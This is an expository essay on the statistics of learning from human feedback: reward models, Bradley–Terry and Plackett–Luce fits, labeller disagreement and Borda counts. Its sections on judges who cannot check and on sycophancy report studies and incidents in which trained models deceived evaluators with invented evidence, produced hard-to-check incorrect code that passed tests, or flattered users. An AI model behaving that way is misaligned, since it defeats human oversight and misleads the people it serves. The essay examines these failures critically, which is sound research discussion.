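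The claim is plainly true for some tasks, such as the backflip that Christiano and colleagues trained a robot to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of sudoku, where checking a solution is trivial, and a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

Alignment researchers disagree about how far this extends. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to this question. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks that checking solutions is generally easy, which would mean that people can safely delegate a lot of work, including to AI systems. Wentworth doubts that checking is generally that easy.

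One objection to the claim that judging is generally easier than writing is that the usual examples are unrepresentative. Sudoku belongs to NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so it is weak evidence about problems outside that class. Judging computer programs can be harder than writing them. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. The judge has the harder task because she has to deal with whatever program she receives, while the writer can keep to programs she understands. However, a judge who can't follow a program can reject it and ask for a clearer one, since she doesn't need to identify every good answer as long as she accepts few bad ones.

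Another objection is that the great majority of texts that look good to a reader aren't good, so a search for texts that look good should mostly find bad ones. This counting argument can't settle the question alone, because it would apply equally to human authors, who also write to convince their readers, and to readers of almost any ability. The answer depends on how well the judge detects faults and how strongly the writer, or the training procedure, exploits the judge's weaknesses.

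This dispute is mainly about whether people could check an AI system's research, a much harder job than the one OpenAI's labellers had. They read short answers to everyday requests, and most of the answers they compared came from the same few models. Nor did the method require them to be better judges than writers. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The better of two random answers is on average 0.56s above the mean. A labeller who picks the better one 70% of the time, however large or small the difference, still gains (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.56s, or a little over 0.2s. She may be unable to write anything as good as either answer, or she may be able to write something better than both. In either case her choice contains information that training can use. (Whether judging is also easier than writing for a neural network to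 learn is a separate question.)

The calculation fails if the labeller picks the better answer less than half the time, because the worse answers are more confident or more flattering. Selecting the answers she prefers will then lower the quality.

### Judges who cannot check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained it with PPO against either a reward model built for this task or a general one trained on public votes between chatbots. In the second, a model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The team chose this reward because they had found that people check programs with a few simple tests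 of their own.

Human judges then evaluated the models before and after this training. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program. They judged one output at a time as right or wrong, so the experiment tested how well people evaluate outputs but not how well they compare them.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged right, before → after |
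|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. On the passages, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, but often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

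Before training, the judges were already wrong about the passages more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% they would get by guessing between two answers. Three minutes is not long enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully. The method assumes that evaluation is easy, and that assumption failed here before optimisation began.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a more basic problem in the training set-up. It cut the passages to about 480 tokens, which they estimate made 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. The policy therefore usually lacked the information needed to identify the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. When they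 repeated the training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

They then fixed the version that used the general reward model by giving the policy and the reward model the full passage, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage must account for much of the gain. They had enough compute to test only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human evaluation.

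*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to consult it. That is legitimate to study, but the passage experiments then show what happens when the reward contains almost no information about truth, so they are poor evidence about reward models that are given the relevant text. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment came from two simple tests, not human comparisons.

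In the original and corrected experiments, human judgement was useful when the evidence was available, but optimising against it produced persuasive nonsense when the evidence was missing. A reward model trained on people's general preferences, with no special training on these passages, made a model considerably more accurate once it could read the text in question. The evidence was available for most of InstructGPT's short answers to customers' requests, although it may not have been for questions that required specialist knowledge.

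### Sycophancy

A judge who has all the evidence may still prefer an answer because it agrees with her. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or endorse their mistaken beliefs. If labellers prefer sycophantic answers, a policy trained on their choices will learn to give them.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. With the other features held equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs, and they were also more likely to prefer the truthful one. When these preferences conflict, which one prevails depends on the answers available.

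A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), suggests that people favour flattering answers only slightly. It analysed three datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid, since counting agreement with a correct claim as sycophancy would exaggerate the problem. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets and showed that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships.

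The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said the update's changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

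OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user trials had shown no serious problem. The Decoder reports that the company released the model because of these results, although some experts had concerns about its style, and that it had no test for sycophancy. The explanation is OpenAI's own, and several changes happened at once, including a memory feature that made the effect stronger, so the incident can't show how much the buttons contributed. It does show that a preference signal can make a model worse in a way that further preference tests don't detect.

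Unlike an InstructGPT labeller, a user who clicks one of these buttons judges a single answer without seeing an alternative, and the answer is to her own question, in which she may have revealed what she hopes to hear. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. At OpenAI these were usually different people, so a labeller had no particular reason to be pleased by an answer that flattered the customer's opinions, and may have been less biased as a result.

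## What can be recovered from noisy comparisons?

Even an unbiased labeller makes mistakes, and her choice shows only which of two answers she prefers. But InstructGPT's training required a score for every answer the policy might write. The statistical explanation of its success is that comparisons contain almost all the information the optimisation requires, and that a reward model fitted to many comparisons averages out much of their noise. Simple algebra supports the first claim, but the second depends on assumptions, only some of which InstructGPT met.

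### One unknown constant per prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so OpenAI had to choose a zero point for its reward model. One could even add a different number c(x) to the scores for each prompt x, say 5 for one prompt and −300 for another, without changing any prediction about answers to the same prompt. Comparisons between such answers therefore can't reveal c(x), however many there are.

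*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the general condition for placing items on a single scale. Comparisons must connect all the items, either directly or through other items. OpenAI's labellers ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, so they never compared a note to the neighbour with an answer to any other request.

The scores therefore don't measure absolute quality. A labeller who finds all four notes excellent may rank them the same way as one who finds them all useless. A note that scores 2 may also be no better than a summary that scores 1.

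### Why the constant does no harm

The missing constants would be a serious gap if the optimisation needed them. To see that it doesn't, take a single prompt and leave out the pretraining term. The policy π then has to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sums run over all possible answers y and π₀ is the reference policy. The solution given earlier assigns each answer the weight π₀(y) · e^( r(y)/β ). With Z for the sum of all the weights, it is

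π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^( r(y)/β ) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) ).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So the objective is highest when π = π*.

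Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change π*, because it multiplies both the weights and Z by e^(c/β), and this factor cancels. The table shows this for three answers with β = 1 and c = 10.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Optimal probability | Weight after adding 10 | Optimal probability after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.78 | 81,377 | 0.78 |
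| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 17,962 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 4,405 | 0.04 |

With the original rewards, this policy reaches an objective of 1.55. The unchanged reference policy would give 1.30. Always choosing the best answer would give 1.31, because the penalty would cancel almost all of the gain in reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and lead to the same optimal policy. Comparisons therefore leave only this amount undetermined, and optimisation doesn't need it. Training that stops well short of the optimum doesn't need it either, because adding c to the reward of every response to a prompt raises every policy's average reward on that prompt by c, which leaves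 the ranking of policies unchanged.

The scale of the rewards does matter. If the three rewards were 4, 2 and 0, the optimal probabilities would be 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, the same as if β had been halved. The estimated scale depends on how consistent the labellers are, since the better answer's estimated lead grows with the share of labellers who choose it. Suppose one answer leads another by two points, so that attentive labellers prefer it 88% of the time, but labellers click at random in a fifth of cases. They then choose it only 80% of the time, and its estimated lead shrinks to 1.4 points. Such random clicking keeps the policy closer to the starting model, much as a higher β would, but doesn't change which answer gets the higher reward.

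### How predictable were the labellers?

Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The reward models predicted labellers' preferences almost as accurately, at 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6 ± 0.9% for new ones.

The agreement rate is also the accuracy of using one labeller's choice to predict another's. The reward models predicted labellers' choices about as accurately as a labeller would. They may still have had more to learn, because a perfect predictor would always pick the answer most labellers prefer, and so could do better than a single labeller.

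A short calculation gives the range in which the limit must lie. Assume that the labellers are exchangeable, so that it makes no difference which of them judges a given pair, and that their errors are independent. For each pair, let q be the probability that a labeller chooses the more popular answer, which makes q at least one half. Two labellers agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one:

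agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

The best possible predictor always names the popular answer and is right with probability q. Writing d for 2q − 1, which lies between 0 and 1, gives

agreement = (1 + d²) / 2 and best accuracy = (1 + d) / 2.

Some pairs are harder than others, so d varies. An average agreement of 0.726 means that d² averages 0.452. Because d is between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than d², so it must average at least 0.452. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so d averages at most 0.672. The best possible accuracy in predicting one labeller's choice is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%.

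The lower end of the range is the limit if labellers are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, where nobody could predict a choice better than chance. The upper end is the limit if every pair divides them 84 to 16. The true limit presumably lies somewhere between. For example, it is about 80% if the true score differences follow a normal distribution under the Bradley–Terry model. OpenAI's reward models may have been at the limit or as much as 11 points below it, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

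In either case, an accuracy of 72% understates how well the reward models knew the labellers' common preferences. If every pair split 84 to 16, a model with this accuracy would name the more popular answer in 83% of pairs. If the pairs were either unanimous or evenly split, it would be right on practically all the unanimous ones. (Both calculations assume that the agreement and accuracy figures come from similar pairs.)

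### Independent errors and shared biases

When labellers' errors are independent, pooling their judgements reduces the error rate. If each labeller identifies the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

Pooling doesn't remove an error that all the labellers share. Let each labeller's impression of an answer equal its true quality plus a bias b, which is the same for everyone, plus an independent error of typical size τ. The average of n impressions then has an expected squared error of

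b² + τ² / n.

With b = 0.5 and τ = 2, one impression has an expected squared error of 4.25, and the average of 16 impressions has an expected squared error of 0.50. Averaging 400 lowers it to 0.26, and adding more labellers cannot bring it below 0.25.

Suppose that, between two equally good answers, labellers choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.41 points. The estimate of this bonus has a standard error of about 0.20 points after 100 such comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. More data makes the estimate more precise, but the reward model still gives longer answers a higher score than they deserve.

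Labellers can agree because they share biases or because they share insight, and their agreement rate doesn't show which. OpenAI's second, unscreened group agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, more often than the screened labellers did. They may have judged more carefully or relied on the same shortcuts. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. This should have reduced their independent errors, but any mistake in the instructions would have affected all of them.

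### One scoring rule for every answer

OpenAI rarely had several opinions of the same pair, so any averaging had to happen across prompts, inside the reward model. This would be impossible if each answer's score could be set independently of the others. With one ranking per prompt, the Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the scores moved further apart, so no finite scores would fit best. The policy's new answers, which no labeller had compared, would have no score at all. A usable reward model has to apply one rule to all answers, so that a judgement about one answer carries over to other answers and other prompts.

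Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simple rule of this kind. They describe every answer by a list of d numerical features, φ(x, y), and take the reward to be their weighted sum:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y).

In a language model, such features can come from the network with its last layer removed. According to Liu and colleagues, this gives 4,096 features in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Training the reward model then means finding the weights θ. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between two answers' features.

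The analysis assumes that the true reward is exactly such a weighted sum and that the features are known in advance and stay fixed. The features and weights must be bounded, and the labellers' choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

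error ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and γ depends on how far apart two scores can be. The error here is the typical mistake in the predicted score difference, averaged over the pairs that labellers compared.

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it. It depends on the number of features, not the number of possible answers. This is the best statistical reason to think that rankings for 33,000 prompts could be enough, since the comparisons only have to determine a few thousand weights.

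The formula can't predict how accurate InstructGPT's reward model should have been, because C is unknown and γ shrinks exponentially as the largest possible score difference grows. γ shrinks because nearly every labeller will choose an answer that is far better than the other, so their choices hardly show whether the score difference is four points or six. Some disagreement among labellers is useful, because without it comparisons would give the order of the answers but not the distances between them.

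### Splitting a ranking into pairs

OpenAI's shortcut of splitting rankings into pairs could distort the estimate, because the pairs in a ranking aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues compare it with a method that uses the probability of the whole ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, a labeller picks the best answer with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on.

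In the earlier example, the reward model gave the four notes scores of 1.8, 0.9, −0.4 and −2.0. With these scores, the Plackett–Luce model gives the order A, B, C, D a probability of 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.83, or 41%. Multiplying the probabilities of the six separate pairs gives 39%. This product is not a proper probability for a ranking, because treating the pairs as independent leaves some probability for circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

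Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods still converge on the true weights. Each pair in a Plackett–Luce ranking, taken on its own, follows the Bradley–Terry model, so splitting the rankings into pairs introduces no systematic error. With many rankings, however, the whole-ranking method has the smaller variance. In their simulations with three features, it had the smaller error for rankings of four and nine items, with a greater advantage for nine. OpenAI's shortcut therefore used the labellers' work less efficiently than it could have, but under these assumptions it did not skew the reward model.

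### Answers outside the data

A reward model can be accurate on the pairs that labellers compared and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose labellers have compared answers A, B and C to some prompt hundreds of times, but answer D only once, and D won by a fluke. The estimated scores might be

| Answer | Estimated score | Margin of error | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
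| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

A policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward will always choose D. Further comparisons among A, B and C won't correct this, because they add no information about D. The average error over the compared pairs can be tiny even when the policy always gives the worst of the four answers.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this problem can persist however much data there is. They construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. When they simulated this case with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times, the estimated weights converged but the policy didn't improve accordingly.

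Their remedy, pessimism, is to have the policy maximise the lowest reward still plausible given the data, rather than the estimated reward. In the table, this policy would choose A. In the four-answer case, its shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, even though it uses the same estimated weights that led the other policy to choose badly.

Pessimism also reduces the range of answers that the comparisons must cover. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward at face value needs good coverage of every answer it might give, including the bad ones. Because a pessimistic policy avoids unfamiliar answers, the comparisons only need to cover the features of the best answers. If the SFT models sometimes wrote very good answers, as seems likely, then InstructGPT's labellers had probably seen the kind of answers the final policy should give.

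OpenAI used a KL penalty rather than calculating lowest plausible rewards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty had a similar effect by keeping the policy close to answers that the data covered, and they present their analysis as a theoretical justification for such penalties. The similarity is limited because the KL penalty discourages answers that were rare under the reference policy, whether or not the reward model is uncertain about them. It penalizes a rare answer with an accurately estimated score as much as an equally rare one with a score based on a fluke.

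The strength of the penalty matters too. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001. With β = 1, the optimal policy chooses D less than 1% of the time, so the penalty works almost as well as pessimism. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it chooses D almost always. At that setting, the penalty could not have protected a fully optimised policy from an error of this size, so it can't fully explain why reward errors did not ruin InstructGPT's answers.

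### What the linear model leaves out

Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reward is linear in a given set of features, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem. If the features already include something like "answers the question" and "is rude", a few thousand comparisons can show how much labellers care about each. The theorem doesn't explain why a network should have such features, or why human preferences should be a simple weighted sum of them. The usual answer is that pretraining supplies the features, but statistics alone can't establish that claim about language models.

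OpenAI also trained the whole 6-billion-parameter network, so the features changed along with the weights. If every parameter were counted as a weight to be estimated, d would be about 6 billion, with at most 1.2 million pairs, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Zhu and colleagues also extend their analysis to smooth nonlinear rewards. With unlimited data, the true reward still minimises the training loss, so the loss function remains sensible. But with limited data, their bound on the error gains a term that depends on how strongly the reward function curves, and this term doesn't disappear as the number of comparisons grows. They leave open how to remove the term, which may reflect a weakness in the proof rather than a real limit on learning. Until someone removes it, there is no guarantee of this kind for a reward model like OpenAI's.

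In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for concentrating on the reward model and assuming that the policy is optimised exactly in a single step. They study whether a policy trained on n prompts will do well on new ones. Their proof uses algorithmic stability, the idea that a training procedure generalises if replacing one training example barely changes the result. They prove that when the features of the training prompts cover most of the feature space, the policy's shortfall on new prompts shrinks with the square root of n.

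This result makes it less surprising that InstructGPT's PPO stage, which trained on some customers' prompts, improved answers to other customers' requests. Li and colleagues also cover training by gradual steps, where the part of the bound due to unfinished optimisation falls very slowly. For the stochastic version, it falls in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

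But their analysis assumes that the policy receives the true reward for each answer, so it doesn't cover noisy labellers or errors in a reward model. It still assumes a linear reward, and it requires the features of all the possible answers to a prompt to be linearly independent. With 4,096 features, a prompt can have at most 4,096 possible answers, but even a short note to a neighbour could be written in far more ways.

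Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how the choice of pairs affects the final policy when comparisons are noisy. Because human judgement costs far more than generating answers, they propose generating many answers to each prompt and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs. Their analysis applies to policies trained with DPO and allows smooth nonlinear scoring functions.

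They derive an upper limit on such a policy's shortfall and a matching lower limit that no method can beat with the same data. Both limits depend on the same matrix, which measures how well the chosen pairs identify the aspects of the model that affect its performance. In experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, choosing pairs by this criterion made better use of a given number of labels than common selection methods did.

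The number of comparisons is therefore a poor measure of how much a reward model can learn from them, because a small set of well-chosen pairs can be more informative than a large set that repeats the same differences. InstructGPT's pairs were not chosen this way, but its prompts covered many kinds of request, and the answers came from models that already wrote fairly well. Comparing two plausible answers is more informative than comparing a good answer with nonsense, because the outcome is harder to predict.

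The analyses by Zhu, Li, Han and their colleagues all assume that every answer has one true reward, which is the same for everyone who judges it.

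## Why does a single score work when people disagree?

Labellers can disagree without anyone making a mistake. One may want a note to a neighbour to be short, while another thinks a short note sounds curt. The reward model still has to give each note one number, and InstructGPT's policy was trained to raise that number for every customer. If the labellers' opinions conflict, the number might not represent what any of them wants.

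### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give conditions under which the Bradley–Terry model describes labelling correctly. As in Thurstone's model, each answer has one true value, which each labeller perceives with some error. The difference between a labeller's errors on the two answers must follow the same bell-shaped distribution, the logistic, for every prompt and pair. Under these conditions, disagreement between labellers is random error. A labeller who always favours short answers violates the condition on errors, because hers vary systematically with length.

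The Bradley–Terry model also assumes what Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then the rate at which A beats C must be at least the larger of those two rates. With rates of 60% and 70%, the model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. But a group can violate transitivity even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals also have cyclic preferences.

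These restrictions keep the model simple. Nine answers have 36 pairwise preference rates, which the Bradley–Terry model describes with eight free numbers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work models comparisons in this general way, which often makes derivations easier but rules out cyclic preferences.

Finally, the relative appeal of two answers must not depend on what else is available. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the assumption requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, so each of the three options gets a third. A real commuter would probably still drive half the time.

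OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine answers at once, and some of these may have been near copies. Suppose two of three answers are near copies, and half the labellers prefer both to the third while the other half prefer the third. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings would score the third answer about 0.25 points below the copies. OpenAI instead split the rankings into pairs, which gives all three the same score because every pair divides the labellers evenly. Splitting the rankings doesn't help if the other answers change a labeller's opinion, for example when a preachy answer seems warmer beside a rude one.

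### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can do its job even if these assumptions are wrong, because optimisation needs to know which answer is better and not the exact chance that a labeller will prefer it. They call the required property order consistency. For a true reward r and an estimated reward r̂, it means that for any two answers a and b,

( r̂(a) − r̂(b) ) · ( r(a) − r(b) ) > 0.

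A reward model is order-consistent if the difference between its scores for any two answers has the same sign as the difference between their true rewards. The sizes of the differences may be quite different. For example, if the true rewards of three answers are 2, 1 and 0, a reward model that scores them 20, 19 and 0 is order-consistent.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the Bradley–Terry model is necessary by comparing it with a simpler classifier, which takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. They trained both kinds of reward model on simulated judgements of answers from six language models, then used each to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier generally did as well or better. The Bradley–Terry model did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

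This experiment supports the argument for best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores affects which answer wins. InstructGPT's policy was trained with a KL penalty, so the sizes of the differences between scores also matter. In the earlier example with β = 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gave optimal probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. Raising the middle reward to 1.9 keeps the order but changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.34 and 0.03.

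Even if the scores get only the order of the answers right, the ideal policy moves probability towards better answers, so its average true reward on a prompt can't fall below the reference policy's. However, the policy may move too far for a small gain, or not far enough for a large one.

The sizes of reward differences matter more when the policy can't adjust each answer separately. Suppose one style of writing produces the best of three answers 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time, while another always produces the middle one. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first style has the higher average reward, 1.2 to 1. Raising the middle reward to 1.5 keeps the answers in the same order but makes the second style better, 1.5 to 1.2. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training constantly involves such trade-offs. InstructGPT's small β would have made a fully optimised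 policy fairly insensitive to the sizes of the differences, but PPO may have stopped well short of full optimisation.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the noisy labels must put most pairs in the true order. This result is too weak to cover InstructGPT, because guaranteeing the right order for even slightly more than half of all pairs requires agreement with over 98% of the labels, and OpenAI's reward models reached only roughly 72%. The proof also assumes that there is a true order and that labellers are more likely than not to follow it, so it supports using a single score when labellers make random mistakes but not when they want different things.

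### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what the score means when labellers want different things. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made the judgement. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. A well-known voting rule is based on the same count.

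The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win share equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win share, so the scores that minimize the loss rank the answers in the same order as their actual win shares.

Suppose 55% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A would win a majority vote against either B or C, by 55% to 45%. B loses to A by that margin but beats C every time. The average win shares are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. With A's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

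| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are far off, and the first has the wrong winner. B may still be the better choice, but that depends on how much people care, which their rankings don't show. The next table gives two possibilities, with each person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

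| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: majority | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1: minority | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Case 1: average | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Case 2: majority | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: minority | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Case 2: average | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

In the first case, B is a compromise that nearly everyone likes, and the majority's choice would leave 45% of people with nothing. In the second, the reward model picks an answer that most people dislike, although A would have satisfied everyone. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, both cases produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average satisfaction from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

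They also show that the fitted scores do have the right order if people's satisfaction varies in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to another. Ordinary random errors can meet this condition, but it fails when an answer matters little to most people and a great deal to a few. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training would make the chatbot mention the grants less, seriously harming the students who need them.

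The reward model's ranking can also depend on which answers labellers see. In the 55–45 example, suppose the SFT model writes A and B equally often, and labellers compare random pairs of its answers. The reward model puts B first if C makes up more than 10% of the answers and A first if C makes up less, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

If every labeller has a consistent ranking and prefers X to Y, the Borda count gives X the higher score. Anyone who prefers Y to a third answer must also prefer X to it, so X wins at least as often as Y against every other answer, and it also beats Y. Disagreement can therefore distort the order only of answers that people disagree about. Nearly everyone who asks for a note to a neighbour would rather get the note than a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 included many gains of this kind, which a single score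 can capture.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons to test the effect of hidden context. In one half of this data, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling which criterion applied to each comparison in the combined data. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

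| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had learned a compromise between the two criteria that nobody had chosen. To fix this, the team used a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. They judged each answer by the bottom of its range, so that it had to do reasonably well on both criteria. In the better of two versions, this reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a similar reward model, which gives a probability to each of several ratings and can therefore represent two opposed camps. Its models did better than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure how well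 a model predicts which answer people prefer, not whether it has identified the camps correctly.

### How much satisfaction can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage that disagreement can do. They give each user her own satisfaction u with every answer, between 0 and 1, and assume that she chooses by her own Bradley–Terry model:

P(she prefers a to b) = σ( k · ( u(a) − u(b) ) ).

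The number k measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. A method's distortion is the highest average satisfaction any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average satisfaction the method's policy achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A perfect method has a distortion of 1.

Some loss is unavoidable because strong preferences count for too little. Suppose k is about 4.6, so that a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best one 99% of the time, 49 points above chance. Someone who cares a tenth as much about which answer wins picks her favourite 61% of the time, 11 points above chance. The first person's preference is ten times as strong but has only about four times the influence on the win rate.

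If each user supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.34 when k is 4.6. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's worst case is higher than this but no higher than its square, 5.5. In that setting, a policy trained on a single score always achieves at least 18% of the possible average satisfaction, compared with 43% for the best method.

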